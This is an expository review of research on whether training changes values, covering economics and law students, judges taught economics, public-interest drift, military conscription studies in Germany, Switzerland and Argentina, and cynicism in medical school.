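The compassion gap was already there in the first year and barely changed, but the gap on unemployment benefits grew from 4 to 22 points. Espín and colleagues conclude that students choose economics because of preferences they already have, and then learn beliefs about other people. They suggest this could explain why researchers tend to find selection effects when they study donations, and training effects when they study games where players must guess what others will do.

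The second half of their conclusion needs more support. The survey compared different students in different years, and about half of the growth in the gap came from lower agreement among students of other subjects. Introductory textbooks also teach that benefits discourage work, so a student could have learned this claim about labour markets without becoming more suspicious of other people. Espín and colleagues acknowledge that the question may measure support for free markets instead. When Girardi and colleagues measured expectations with money at stake, they found no clear change.

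### Law students with different teachers

Economics majors may differ from other students mainly because of who chooses the major, so it helps to study people who did not choose to learn economics. Yale Law School requires all new students to take the same four courses in their first term and randomly assigns them to instructors. Some instructors approach contracts and accident law as economists and ask which rules make the best use of resources. Others draw on philosophy or history and pay more attention to fairness between the parties. *Exposure to Ideology and Distributional Preferences* (Fisman, Kariv and Markovits, 2009) tested 66 students up to three years after that term. The study classed 21 as taught by economists, 19 as taught by humanists and 26 as neutral.

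Each student made 50 decisions about dividing tokens with an anonymous person, and the amount that person received for each token given up varied. Suppose a student has 60 tokens, and the other person receives two for each one given up. A student who wants equal payoffs gives up 20, so that both end with 40. A student who wants the largest total gives up all 60. If the other person receives only half a token for each one given up, the student who wants equal payoffs gives up 40, so that both end with 20, and the student who wants the largest total gives up nothing. A student's choices at different rates therefore show whether the student cares more about equality or about the total, separately from how selfish the student is.

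Students taught by economists put more weight on the total. They were also more selfish, devoting an estimated 21 percentage points less of their budget to the other person than students taught by humanists did (margin of error about 1 to 41 points). The difference in actual giving was smaller than this estimate because of how the statistical model treats people who gave nothing. Nine of the 21 students taught by economists kept everything, compared with 13 of the other 45.

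In a second round, the researchers labelled the division with the largest total, the equal division and a compromise between them. When giving was expensive, so that keeping everything produced the largest total, students taught by economists chose the largest total 82 percent of the time, up from 71 percent without the label. When giving was cheap, so that the largest total required giving everything away, they chose it only 4 percent of the time, down from 6.5 percent. They seem to have used the principle of maximizing the total as an excuse to keep more. Students taught by humanists seem to have made excuses too, since they chose equal division more often once it was labelled, but only when giving was cheap.

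The Yale study is an important exception to the view that economics changes only beliefs, because neither expectations nor strategy matters in this game. But although students were assigned to teachers at random, they chose whether to take part in the experiment. Markovits, one of the three researchers, was among the instructors classed as humanists. Of the 49 students enrolled in his contracts course, 19 took part, compared with 22 of the 223 in Guido Calabresi's course on accident law, which supplied the most of the 66 participants. Students who volunteer for a study linked to their own teacher may be unusually generous, which would make students taught by economists look selfish by comparison.

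Teachers' politics seem to have less influence. Baum, Endara and Paulson (2026), in *Do Faculty Affect Student Partisanship*, compared students at an American state university who took the same courses under different instructors. They estimate that taking about three more courses with Democratic instructors made students 0.4 percentage points less likely to be Democrats, which they treat as no effect. But party loyalty is a different outcome from generosity, and instructors can keep their political opinions out of class, while an economist teaching contracts cannot avoid teaching economics.

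### Judges who took an economics course

Most of the gap in generosity between economics students and others seems to come from selection, and the evidence that teaching lowers their expectations of other people is suggestive but thin. The evidence that studying economics changes policy judgments is stronger. In *Ideas Have Consequences*, Ash, Chen and Naidu (2026) studied the Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges, an intensive course that trained almost half of American federal judges between 1976 and 1999. They compared each judge's decisions before and after the course. Judges of all backgrounds wanted to attend, and the institute admitted them first come, first served, which limits selection. After the course, judges used more economic language, ruled against regulatory agencies more often and imposed more severe criminal sentences.

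In an earlier version, Ash, Chen and Naidu (2022) estimated that trained judges became about 10 percentage points more likely to vote against labour and environmental agencies and about 4 points more likely to send a defendant to prison, and that their sentences became about 13 percent longer. The votes against agencies had not been rising before the judges attended, so the judges do not appear to have signed up because their views were already changing. They also did not begin to cite Republican-nominated judges more often, as they might have if the course had simply made them more conservative.

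The rulings match what the institute taught. Conservative foundations and businesses provided much of its funding, and although its lecturers included liberal economists, the conservatives taught more emphatically. One of them, Armen Alchian, told a magazine that he wanted to show judges that "what you thought was bad really may not be". The material on crime followed the economist Gary Becker, who assumed that criminals weigh their expected punishment, which is the chance of being caught multiplied by the length of the sentence. A 20 percent chance of five years in prison and a 10 percent chance of ten years both come to one year. If policing is expensive and prison seems cheap, longer sentences look like the efficient way to deter crime.

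A judge who accepts this reasoning may impose a longer sentence out of the same concern for victims as before, and gains nothing personally by doing so. The rulings therefore do not show that economics made the judges selfish. The judges could have changed their beliefs about how criminals respond to punishment, become more willing to put total benefits ahead of fairness to the defendant, or both. Researchers can't tell which from court records.

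## Law school, grades and the job market

Since at least the 1960s, critics of American law schools have argued that learning to "think like a lawyer" changes people because it means learning to set one's own morality aside. For *Socialization Effects of Professional School*, Erlanger and Klegon (1977) interviewed 15 law students near the end of their degrees, and all of them said that learning to think this way was the biggest change they had undergone. They described it as being able to tell a legal issue from other issues, see several sides of a problem, reason formally and express themselves without emotion. None of these skills obviously requires indifference to right and wrong, so critics have to explain how learning them could change what a student cares about.

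### What critics blame in the classroom

First-year courses mostly use the case method. Students read judges' decisions in old disputes, and the professor questions them in front of the class about the facts, the rule the court applied and whether different facts would change the result. Saying that the result is unfair does not answer these questions. *Moral Judgment of Law Students Across Three Years* (Landsman and McNeel, 2004) retells a story, probably invented, in which a student asks whether the outcome of a contract case is just, and the professor replies that the class is there to study law. *From Idealists to Hired Guns?* (Bliss, 2018) describes a milder pattern that the anthropologist Elizabeth Mertz found in real classrooms, where professors generally allowed wider discussion of policy only after removing much of a case's emotional, moral and political context. Critics fear that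 students who set this context aside for a year will keep doing so in their own work.

Students also rehearse arguing for either side, which prepares them for the professional principle that a lawyer should serve a client zealously without judging the client's cause. The usual defence is that lawyers' special role in society can make it right for them to do things that would be wrong for anyone else. Landsman and McNeel cite critics who find this defence weak and add that lawyers take a moral stance even by ignoring moral questions. Landsman and McNeel also describe a study by Granfield and Koenig in which a number of young lawyers followed professional values by default when these conflicted with moral ones.

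Other complaints concern what the courses cover and how professors run them. Erlanger and Klegon report that until the late 1960s most required courses dealt with business or took its point of view. Duncan Kennedy, a Harvard law professor, argued in the early 1980s that the professor's power over the class trains students to accept hierarchy, so that by graduation they see no real alternative to working at a conventional firm.

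The classroom may not have so much influence. By the mid-1970s many schools had added courses on poverty, discrimination and the environment, and Erlanger and Klegon thought that the teachers might care about these subjects as much as the students did. Law professors also give students little chance to see how practicing lawyers work. Debra Schleef, whose research Bliss cites, found that most law students had little trouble separating their true beliefs from their actions as lawyers, so they may have learned a role without changing their values.

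### Wisconsin, Denver and Harvard

Erlanger and Klegon tested the charge on the University of Wisconsin law school class of 1976. They surveyed students in the summer before law school and again in the spring of the second year. Their analysis covers 136 students who answered both surveys, all of them white, because few nonwhite students responded. The study focused on public interest work, meaning work for people and groups that the legal system has historically underrepresented. The first three rows of the table show average agreement on a five-point scale.

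| | Before law school | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Free or cheap work for the poor is part of a lawyer's duty | 4.18 | 3.95 |
| Lawyers should lead the way in social change | 4.22 | 4.11 |
| Corporate complexities create lawyers' most important work | 2.13 | 2.04 |
| Chance to do free work is "definitely not important" in choosing a job | 28% | 56% |
| Mentioned social reform work among jobs they would like | 49% | 36% |

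The students' attitudes hardly changed. Of five questions about what lawyers should do, only the one on free work showed a statistically significant change, of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Their plans changed much more. Of the 67 students who had mentioned social reform work at the start, 33 no longer did, while 14 of the other 69 had begun to. Yet students did not become more attracted to corporate practice, and their rating of a job at a large firm fell from 0.65 to 0.45 on a scale from 0 (unacceptable) to 2 (desirable).

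The students also rated how much each of 24 jobs used a lawyer's special skills. Ratings rose most for tax work and estate planning for the rich. They fell most for defending political radicals in the style of William Kunstler and for investigating government agencies in the style of the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. Students explained that Nader had no client and didn't need a law degree to do that work. But they still gave high ratings to major lawsuits over civil liberties and the environment. Law school seems to have narrowed their idea of how lawyers work more than their idea of whom lawyers should serve.

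Erlanger and Klegon concluded that the changes were much smaller than critics had claimed, and that law school might not have caused all of them. They had no comparison group, the country's political mood was changing, and people may become less radical as they take on responsibilities. Jobs were also getting scarcer. One student with an excellent record and a stated interest in reform said, "I'll take whatever job I can get!"

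Erlanger, Cahill and colleagues (1996), in *Law Student Idealism and Job Choice*, followed the same class into its first jobs. Over half of the 128 students with usable answers had expressed some interest in reform work before law school, but only 13 percent started out in legal aid, as public defenders or in nonprofit organizations. The share was 26 percent among those who had wanted almost nothing but reform work and 5 percent among those who had never mentioned it. Past behaviour predicted first jobs better than stated plans did. Among the students who had expressed an interest, 35 percent of those who had joined a demonstration in college took such a job, and none of the others did. Those who took part in a law school program with a social purpose, such as legal help for prisoners, were also more likely to take one (39 against 16 percent), though with so few students the difference could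 be due to chance.

Researchers call the decline in public interest plans "public interest drift", and other studies have reported larger declines. Robert Stover found that the share of University of Denver students who hoped to do public interest work fell from a third to a sixth in the late 1970s. Robert Granfield found that as many as 70 percent of first-year students at Harvard wanted such work in the 1980s. Bliss reports that by the third year only 2 percent planned to take public interest jobs. But Erlanger and colleagues describe the 2 percent as students who preferred legal aid, which is only one kind of public interest work, so the two Harvard figures may not be comparable.

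### High grades and lucrative careers

*Does legal education have undermining effects on law students?* (Sheldon and Krieger, 2004) provides stronger evidence that values themselves change. Sheldon and Krieger measured well-being, values and motivation in students as they went through one law school, then repeated the first-year part of the study at another. Intrinsic motivation means doing something because it is interesting or enjoyable, rather than for a reward or to avoid a penalty.

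The students arrived happier than a comparison group of undergraduates, but their well-being fell steeply during the first year. Their intrinsic motivation also fell. They came to care less about community service and more about appearance, and these changes were correlated with the loss of well-being. The declines persisted through the second and third years, and the basic first-year results also appeared at the second school.

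The comparison with undergraduates shows that the students didn't arrive unhappy, but not how their values would have changed without law school. Bliss also describes orientation speeches that celebrate public service, which may have inflated students' initial ratings of it. Exhaustion from first-year exams may have temporarily lowered later ratings, though this is less likely because the decline persisted.

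Sheldon and Krieger also found that students with the most intrinsic motivation earned the highest grades, and that high grades then predicted a shift in career preferences toward lucrative, stressful work and away from service. This is the closest that research on law students comes to showing that people who get better at law also come to want different things.

But good grades also help students get well-paid jobs. Erlanger and colleagues note that large firms recruit students with high grades and may refuse to interview the rest, while public interest employers care less about grades. Two students might both prefer legal aid to a small-town practice, but prefer a large firm to either because of the salary. When they start law school, neither expects an offer from a large firm, so both plan to work in legal aid. One then earns top grades and plans to join a large firm instead. She has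 become more competent and has moved toward better-paid work, but her values are still the same as her classmate's.

The Wisconsin results fit this reading. Erlanger and Klegon compared students who started with the same level of interest in large firms. Interest rose by 0.34 points on the scale from 0 to 2 among those who made the Dean's List, an honour for high grades, three or four times in two years, and fell by 0.24 among those who never made it. Skill could explain the rise, but the fall looks more like students giving up on jobs they were unlikely to get. The later follow-up points the same way, though with tiny numbers. None of the eight students who had wanted reform work and made the Dean's List three or four times took a public interest job.

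Grades measure a student's rank as well as skill. Even students near the bottom of the class learn to read cases and argue from them, so if legal reasoning itself weakened concern for others, they should change too. Community service values did decline across Sheldon and Krieger's whole sample, but they linked grades to career preferences rather than to this decline. High-scoring students may also have had more room to change. If those with the most intrinsic motivation began with the strongest preference for service, some of their shift could be the usual tendency of extreme answers to move toward the average. A sharper test would compare students just above and just below the grade at which firms offer interviews, because they have nearly equal skill but different opportunities.

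The lucrative jobs that good students get don't seem to make them happier. Krieger and Sheldon (2015), in *What Makes Lawyers Happy?*, surveyed several thousand lawyers in four states and found that those in large firms and other prestigious positions were less happy than public service lawyers, despite much better grades and pay. The survey was done at a single point in time, so the difference may exist because happier people choose public service.

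### How students end up at large firms

From 2008 to 2014, Bliss followed three groups of students at a leading law school known for public interest work, to study the change in plans as it happened. The study included 153 interviews, observation of hiring events and "identity maps", on which students showed how being a lawyer related to the rest of their identity. Bliss's summary, *Drifting Law Students* (The Practice, 2018), focuses on the 18 of 66 participants who preferred public interest jobs in their first year but had taken internships at large firms by their second.

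Some sceptics think drift is an illusion, because students who always wanted money claim better motives when they arrive. Bliss found that the students had exaggerated, but mostly to one another. They told friends they were certain about public interest work, but admitted in interviews that their plans were vague and that they might consider large firms. Still, some were so distressed when they later applied to firms that Bliss thinks their original preferences were genuine.

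After the first year, the students' views had barely changed. Many still called themselves public interest lawyers and spoke of corporate law with contempt, even as they uploaded their résumés to the firms' hiring program. They described applying as a precaution. Large firms make offers early in the second year, but public interest employers may not hire until the third year or later, so a student who waits risks ending up without a job. One student compared hoping for a desirable public interest job to planning to play major league baseball.

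The interviews with firms affected the students more. Students had expected the firms' lawyers to be "evil" and "soulless" but often found them likeable. The students also had to explain repeatedly why they wanted the job. One who had told interviewers about an interest in commercial litigation said afterwards, "I don't know if I grew to believe it." By spring, many gave reasons for their choice that they did not find convincing, and nearly all said they would stay at the firm only temporarily. On their identity maps, the lawyer's role had often moved from the centre to the edge.

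In this account, recruitment matters more than teaching, but Bliss did not directly study the classroom's effect, and a first-year course could have made the students easier to recruit. The study covered only eighteen people at one elite school. Someone who has just accepted a corporate job may also find it easier to tell a researcher that the job is temporary than to admit that money has become more important.

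The statistical studies that Bliss reviews repeatedly fail to find a strong link between how much students owe and which jobs they take. At Wisconsin, among those who had wanted reform work, students with the largest debts were the least likely to take it (10 percent), but those with the next largest were the most likely (36 percent). Students still often blame debt, and Granfield found that 58 percent of Harvard students said loans had influenced their decision to work for private firms. Pay seems to make more difference than debt. Christa McGill found that students were more likely to join firms when the firm salaries within their reach exceeded public interest salaries by more, though this did not explain all of the drift toward firms.

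An experiment at New York University's law school suggests that the feeling of being in debt, as well as the cost, affects students' career choices. Erica Field compared students whose scholarships waived tuition from the start with students who borrowed and could have their loans forgiven after ten years of public interest work. The scholarship group was more likely to pursue public interest jobs. The form of financial aid therefore changed career choices without any attempt to change the students' values.

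### Moral judgment and ethics courses

Career plans depend on money and opportunity, so it helps to test moral thinking directly. Landsman and McNeel gave the Defining Issues Test to students who entered the University of Minnesota's law school in 1999. For each of five dilemmas, students rate twelve possible reasons for acting and rank the four most important. The score is the percentage of the ranking's weight that goes to reasons based on principles that apply to everyone, such as the right to life, rather than on self-interest, other people's approval or obeying the law.

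New students averaged 49.6 on the moral judgment test, at least as high as most other groups of beginning professional students. Women averaged about 53 in every year. Men averaged 47 in the first year and 45 in the third, and the average for conservative students fell from 41 to 37. But the averages for different years mostly come from different students, because 170 took the first test and only about 60 took each of the later ones. The 40 who took all three showed no significant change. If individual scores typically change by about 12 points, a group of 40 could reliably detect only an average change of about five points or more. Landsman and McNeel conclude that law school has no significant effect on moral judgment, which is a reasonable conclusion about large effects.

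Their results also show how much students differ at the start. Those most interested in altruistic work, such as legal aid or human rights, scored 57 in their first weeks, while those least interested scored 43. In a separate study of practicing lawyers, V. A. Long found a smaller gap, with public interest lawyers averaging 54 and private lawyers 47. Selection could therefore explain the whole difference between the two kinds of lawyer. Among first-year students, liberals scored 13 points higher than conservatives, so the test may partly measure politics.

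Ethics courses can raise the scores, depending on how they are taught. Willging and Dunn tested 41 students before and after a traditional lecture course on professional responsibility, and the average barely changed, from 52.2 to 52.8. Steven Hartwell taught the subject in small discussion seminars, and the average among 78 students rose from 45.3 to 56.9. Comparison classes showed no significant change, and the gains were still there four months later.

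The gain Hartwell found is nearly as large as the gap between new liberal and conservative students, but students were not randomly assigned to the classes, and some of the gain may be skill in moral argument. Some evidence suggests that the test predicts conduct. For example, auditors with higher scores were less likely to give in to a client during a dispute. But this correlation does not show that raising a law student's score would make the student behave better in practice.

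### Changed plans and changed values

A student's values have changed if the student would now choose differently between the same options. Law students rarely face the same options twice, because their grades, debts and job offers change. Three of Bliss's participants came close to doing so. They had switched from public interest plans to large firms, but went into public interest work after the firms deferred or withdrew their offers. Their earlier preference had evidently survived, although by then they also had less to give up.

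Most of the evidence on drift is better explained by changed plans than by changed values. The main exception is the fall in community service values that Sheldon and Krieger measured, which is harder to attribute to job offers because it appeared across the whole sample. But students rated those values on a questionnaire during an unhappy period, and no one has shown that legal reasoning caused the fall. The Yale experiment, in which students taught by economists gave less to others, is better evidence that something taught in a law school can affect generosity, but it tested the effect of economics rather than legal reasoning.

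A change in career plans can last. Bliss's students expected to leave their firms within a few years, but in the Wisconsin class, Erlanger and colleagues found that 74 percent of graduates who began in firms of ten or more lawyers were still in firms of that size nine years later. Only two people had moved from a conventional first job into legal aid, public defence or a nonprofit. Many of the others had never wanted such work, so these figures don't show how often students who drift away from it return. Public interest careers were much less stable, since 14 of the 17 graduates who started in one had left it. Those who left had not necessarily stopped caring. In an earlier study, Erlanger found that lawyers who had worked in a federal legal program for the poor were more likely than other lawyers to have minority clients and to do social reform work.

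## Military training

Armies often claim to change what their recruits value, which law schools rarely do. Marine Corps Recruit Depot San Diego (2026) describes its 13 weeks of training as a process that "transforms individuals into Marines", and credits drill instructors with instilling honor, courage and commitment. Recruits leave home, wear a uniform and practise the required conduct all day, and are rewarded or punished for how well they do it. The psychologist Joshua Jackson, interviewed for Washington University in St. Louis' *Military service changes personality, makes vets less agreeable*, calls this one of the few situations where "an individual's daily actions and expectations are completely controlled by someone else". Bardi and colleagues found little change in police trainees' values, but police training mainly changed the trainees' working day, so if training can change values,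 the effect should be clearer in soldiers.

Many soldiers are also conscripts who, like language models, did not choose their training. Studying them avoids much of the self-selection that complicates studies of lawyers and economists.

### Surveys at boot camp

In 2006 the general in charge of Fort Jackson, a US Army training base, told army researchers that commanders could measure recruits' fitness and skills but didn't know whether training changed their attitudes and values. In response, Cobb, Sluss and colleagues surveyed 1,863 recruits on arrival, around the middle of training and just before graduation (*Improving the Trainee Socialization Process in Basic Combat Training*, 2011). Recruits came to identify more strongly with the army and with being a soldier, whatever their personality. Those who thought their drill sergeants lived by the army's values identified with the army most.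 But recruits already identified with the army fairly strongly when they arrived. Stronger identification also doesn't necessarily mean that their values changed, since someone can feel like a soldier without caring any more or less about fairness.

*Values Research* gave the Schwartz survey of values to 481 male Marine recruits before and after 12 weeks of boot camp, and compared their answers with those of 252 drill instructors. The recruits' priorities moved closer to the instructors'. *We Make Marines* (Becker, 2013) found that 248 recruits scored higher on honor, courage and identity as Marines after boot camp and its final event, the Crucible.

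These are the results the Marine Corps hopes for, but neither study followed a comparison group of young civilians. The recruits had also volunteered, and they answered while still in training, after three months with drill instructors, when they knew which answers about honor were expected. Neither study surveyed them again after they had left the Marines.

### Soldiers and civilians in Germany and Switzerland

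Jackson, Thoemmes and colleagues (2012), in *Military Training and Personality Trait Development*, followed men after they left service. Their subjects were German high school students who later had to spend nine months in either the army or civilian service. They could choose which, but civilian service required a burdensome application for conscientious objector status. Those who went into the army were already less agreeable at school than those who chose civilian service, by 0.29 standard deviations. They were also slightly less neurotic and less open to new experience.

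To allow for these differences, the researchers matched soldiers with civilians whose personalities had been similar before service. This left 241 soldiers and 628 civilians, according to *Be all you can be* (Fradera, 2012). Two years after the first test, both groups had become more conscientious, more agreeable and less neurotic, as young adults usually do. The groups differed only in agreeableness, which rose by 0.32 standard deviations among the civilians and 0.21 among the soldiers.

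The soldiers became more agreeable, but by about 0.11 standard deviations less than their peers. That difference is well under half of the gap that existed before anyone enlisted. If the matched groups had started out equal, a randomly chosen soldier would be less agreeable than a randomly chosen peer about 53 times in 100.

Five years after training, when many of the men were at university or in work, the former soldiers were still slightly less agreeable than the men who had done civilian service. Situational adjustment can't easily explain this, because the soldiers had left the barracks long before. Jackson and colleagues say they don't know whether something in military life, such as combat techniques, held agreeableness back, or whether soldiers missed experiences that make other young men more agreeable. The comparison group spent those months doing community service, which may itself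 make people warmer and more cooperative, so the army may not be the cause of the difference.

In *Compulsory Military Service and Personality Development*, Schult and Sparfeldt (2015) looked for the same effect in the German Socio-Economic Panel, a large national survey. They identified 129 men who had done military or civilian service between the 2005 and 2009 personality surveys. The table shows the men's average agreeableness on a scale from 1 to 7.

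| | 2005 | 2009 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military service (55 men) | 5.08 | 5.17 | +0.09 |
| Civilian service (74 men) | 5.38 | 5.20 | −0.18 |
| Gap | −0.30 | −0.03 | +0.27 |

The 2005 gap of 0.33 standard deviations is close to the one Jackson and colleagues found before service. By 2009 it had almost disappeared, whereas the earlier study's results imply that it would have grown. However, the two groups' changes did not differ significantly, and with so few men the panel study could reliably detect only a difference of at least about half a standard deviation. That is more than four times the effect Jackson and colleagues reported, so the panel result casts some doubt on their finding but can't refute it. Jackson and colleagues studied only academic-track students in one German state, while the panel covered every type of school nationwide but measured each trait with just three questions.

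A larger study from Switzerland found a different pattern. *Personality Change Through Military Training in Switzerland* (Heitz, Annen and Bleidorn, 2026) compared 1,191 soldiers with 441 civilians over 54 weeks, beginning with 18 weeks of basic training. The soldiers arrived more conscientious and less open-minded than the civilians. Selection could explain these differences even under conscription, because only about 70 percent of male citizens do basic training (Annen, *Leader's Selection and Development in a Conscript Army*). During training, the soldiers gained more than the civilians in extraversion, conscientiousness, emotional stability and self-esteem. The study found no effect of training on agreeableness. After training, the two groups changed in similar ways, so the soldiers kept their gains relative to the civilians.

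The choice of comparison group could explain why conscientiousness rose more among soldiers than civilians in Switzerland but not in Germany. The German studies compared soldiers with civilians who were also doing compulsory service, and conscientiousness rose in both groups. If the Swiss civilians were mostly carrying on with ordinary life, the Swiss study instead compared military service with no service.

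Timing may also explain part of the result. The Swiss researchers tested soldiers at the end of training, when someone who has kept a spotless locker for 18 weeks will naturally describe himself as organized. The later surveys suggest that timing was not the whole explanation, but participation had fallen from 1,632 to as few as 288, so a partial return to old habits would be hard to see. Heitz also works at the Swiss army's Military Academy at ETH Zurich, and soldiers who knew that the army was asking may have wanted to look mature.

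Whichever result is right, all three studies measured personality traits rather than moral values. Jackson told the Association for Psychological Science that he couldn't say whether the change was good or bad (*Does The Military Make The Man*).

### The Argentine draft lottery

Argentina's draft lottery is the closest thing to a randomized experiment on military service. For most of the twentieth century, a yearly lottery assigned a number from 1 to 1,000 to each possible three-digit ending of a man's national identity number. Those digits have nothing to do with character. The government then announced a cutoff, and men with lottery numbers above it had to serve for at least a year unless they failed a medical examination or were exempt, for example because their families depended on them.

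Conscripts spent only the first one to three months learning to fight. After that, they did jobs such as cooking, painting or repairing trucks, but still marched, obeyed orders and saluted the flag every day. The lottery therefore measures the effect of the whole experience, not just of learning to fight.

*Nation-Building Through Military Service* (Ronconi and Ramos-Toro, 2023) surveyed 3,086 men aged 47 to 78, decades after their draft lottery. Of those with low lottery numbers, 12 percent had served anyway, mostly as volunteers. About 51 percent of those with high numbers had served, so a high number raised the chance of serving by 39 percentage points. Dividing the difference in outcomes between the two groups by 0.39 essentially gives the effect of service on men who served only because the lottery required it. These men came from somewhat less educated families than the rest of the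 sample.

An earlier study of the same lottery, *The Long-Term Effect of Military Conscription on Personality and Beliefs* (Ertola Navajas, López Villalba and colleagues, 2020), surveyed 1,133 men who had been eligible for the draft between 1976 and 1994 and found large effects on political beliefs. The first column of figures shows the share of men with low lottery numbers who agreed with each view.

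| Belief | Low-number men who agreed | Effect of serving (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Coups against elected governments can be justified | 7% | +18 |
| People should have the right to bear arms | 16% | +15 |
| Military service should be compulsory | 43% | +17 |
| Violence to solve conflicts can be justified | 19% | +9 (not significant) |
| Intervening in foreign countries can be justified | 24% | +9 (not significant) |

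Conscripts also scored about 7 percent lower on a tolerance scale, 5 percent higher on conservatism and 10 percent higher on belligerence. Ertola Navajas and colleagues also describe them as more disciplined and more authoritarian, but neither effect was statistically significant. The effect on discipline was close to zero, which is surprising because discipline is one of the habits armies work hardest to instil.

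Only 6 percent of the men invited to this survey completed it, but the low response rate probably didn't create the effects. The share of men with high numbers was almost the same in the sample (48.7 percent) as in the population (47.7 percent), so being called up doesn't seem to have affected who answered. The researchers also checked whether drawing a high number could change a man's views even if he never served. Men born in 1976 went through the lottery, but the government abolished conscription before they had to report for service. Among them, those with high and low numbers did not differ significantly on any outcome.

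Conscription also seems to have affected behaviour. Galiani, Rossi and Schargrodsky (2011), cited by Ertola Navajas and colleagues, studied the same lottery and found that men who served were more likely to get a criminal record as adults. Poorer job prospects probably don't explain this, because conscription had little effect on employment or earnings. The finding is a reason not to rely only on questionnaires, although a criminal record also depends on whom the police catch.

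### National pride without a change in altruism

Some of the beliefs in the earlier survey are more political than moral, and a man may support compulsory service because he thinks it helps young people. Ronconi and Ramos-Toro came closer to measuring moral values. Their civic values index combines voting with disapproval of tax evasion and vigilante justice. They also measured altruism, reciprocity and "moral universalism", meaning how equally people treat those who share their religion, language or politics and those who don't. The table gives the effects of serving in standard deviations.

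| Outcome | Effect of serving | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Pride in and attachment to Argentina | +0.23 | ±0.21 |
| Civic values | +0.02 | ±0.20 |
| Altruism | −0.01 | ±0.20 |
| Returning favours | −0.03 | ±0.22 |
| Punishing unfair treatment | +0.09 | ±0.20 |
| Moral universalism | −0.04 | ±0.24 |

Military service made men more attached to their country but had no detectable effect on altruism or fairness to outsiders. Because the lottery rules out selection, this is the best evidence in the military research that an institution can change some values without changing others. However, the margins of error allow for a fall in altruism of about a fifth of a standard deviation, roughly as large as the rise in national attachment. The altruism and reciprocity scores also come from a survey, not from observed behavior.

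The conscripts also seem to have become more open to other Argentinians. They felt similar to more of their compatriots (4.8 out of ten, compared with 4.1), were less likely to object to neighbours from certain other groups, and had a wider mix of close friends. The earlier survey found lower tolerance, but it measured whether people agreed with general statements, while Ronconi and Ramos-Toro asked about particular neighbours and friends. A man could easily become less patient with people in general while feeling at home with compatriots from the kinds of backgrounds he had known in the barracks.

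Ronconi and Ramos-Toro asked the men to describe in their own words which values the army passed on to conscripts. Many mentioned the homeland, comradeship, obedience or order, and some said that service was a waste of time. Few mentioned anything like civic duty. These answers fit the results, in which national attachment changed but civic values did not. Men who had served were also more likely to say that they still talked about these lessons, which may have helped the lessons last for decades.

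Ronconi and Ramos-Toro argue that conscripts even absorbed the politics of the government they served under. The effect of service on civic values was 0.46 standard deviations more positive after Argentina returned to democracy in 1983 than before. Service under an interventionist president made conscripts 21 percentage points more likely to favour regulating the economy, while service under his free-market successor made them 84 points less likely to. The 84-point estimate is hard to believe, because only about half of the men with low draft lottery numbers favoured regulation, and it is useful at most for its direction. Ertola Navajas and colleagues found no significant difference between men who served under dictatorship and those who served under democracy, though they measured other beliefs.

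Mixing with other conscripts explains only part of the change. The effect on national attachment was much larger for men who served outside their home province, but it was still 0.20 standard deviations for those who stayed. Peers can nonetheless influence soldiers' values. In a Norwegian experiment by Dahl, Kotsadam and Rooth, which Ertola Navajas and colleagues describe, male soldiers randomly assigned to work with women developed more egalitarian views about gender. They had the same training as their comrades, so the difference came from the people they trained and worked with.

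### Training without combat

War can change soldiers in ways that have little to do with training, but most of the men in these studies never fought. The German conscripts saw almost no combat. Two groups of Argentine conscripts served around the time of the 1982 war with Britain over the Falkland Islands (Malvinas), but the army sent only 5.8 percent of them to the islands.

Peacetime service was enough to produce the rise in national attachment. Ronconi and Ramos-Toro estimate an effect of 0.31 standard deviations for men who served in peacetime. For those who served during the Malvinas war or an earlier internal conflict, the estimate was −0.11, which could be due to chance. These men's civic values fell by 0.40 standard deviations. Few of them went into battle, so fighting can't be the main cause of the fall. It may reflect anger at the government that sent conscripts to war. Ertola Navajas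 and colleagues found no such difference for the men who served during the Malvinas war.

Combat itself may harden people toward an enemy in particular. In an Israeli study that Ertola Navajas and colleagues cite, Grossman, Manekin and Miodownik used the health rankings that determine eligibility for combat to estimate its effects. They found that combat made soldiers more hostile to the other side and less willing to support negotiation. *Values and Attitudes across Peace Operations*, a thesis about Swedish soldiers in Afghanistan, argues that most soldiers' values and attitudes toward violence should still stay stable, partly because deployment suits the people who go.

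*Does Deployment to War Affect Public Service Motivation?* found a more mixed effect in two companies of soldiers surveyed before and after a tour in Afghanistan in 2011. The soldiers became less compassionate but more committed to the public interest, while their willingness to sacrifice themselves did not change systematically. They had finished training before the first survey, so the fall in compassion is better evidence about deployment than about learning to be a soldier.

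## Conduct that changes only at work, in medicine and banking

Argentine conscripts remained more attached to their country decades after leaving the army. Other changes may last only while a person is in the role. A surgeon may make jokes in the operating theatre that she would never make at home. The sociologist Howard Becker called this "situational adjustment" in the 1960s.

If people adjust to a role but keep their old values, their conduct should change soon after they enter it, vary with the setting during the day, and revert when they leave. Reverting does not fully prove that they had only adjusted, though, because a banker who becomes a teacher has entered another role with its own demands.

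### Cynicism in medical school

*The Sociology of Medical Education*, a review by Bloom from the 1960s, describes a fear among American medical educators that too much concern with science was dehumanizing future doctors. Eron tested this by following medical, nursing and law students through their training with a questionnaire on cynicism, which he defined as "contemptuous disbelief in man's sincerity of motives or rectitude of conduct". The nursing students became less cynical. The medical students started out humanitarian and became more cynical, while the law students started out cynical and became less so, and these two groups finished at about the same level.

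Other researchers reported similar declines. Gordon and Mensh gave first-year and final-year medical students a test that makes people choose between six values in dealing with others. The final-year students gave less priority to helping people. But the study didn't follow the same students over time, and the test measured only how important each value was relative to the others.

In *The Fate of Idealism in Medical School* (1958), Howard Becker and Blanche Geer disputed the idea that medical schools turn idealists into cynics. By Bloom's account, they argued that students were replacing naive ideas about medicine with more realistic and specific ones, as young people do elsewhere, and that doctors need this realism to be effective. Eron's results fit that argument fairly well. If medical students arrived with a flattering stereotype of people and law students with an unflattering one, experience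 would move their views in opposite directions and leave the two groups close together.

Becker, Geer and their colleagues studied students at the University of Kansas Medical School mainly by spending time with them. Becker (1993), in *How I Learned What a Crock Was*, recalls arriving in the autumn of 1955 with little idea of what to do beyond "hanging around with the students". This let the researchers compare how students behaved in front of their teachers and among themselves, which a questionnaire can't do. The students cooperated with the faculty to get through the course, but were more independent and critical in private. They had apparently learned to act as the school required without coming to share its outlook.

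The Kansas researchers also concluded that students did not take on a doctor's role, because the school kept denying them responsibility, which reminded them that they weren't doctors. If that is right, much of their cynicism was a response to being a student, and their idealism about medicine should recover as graduation approaches. If medical school had hardened them, they should remain cynical once they are practicing.

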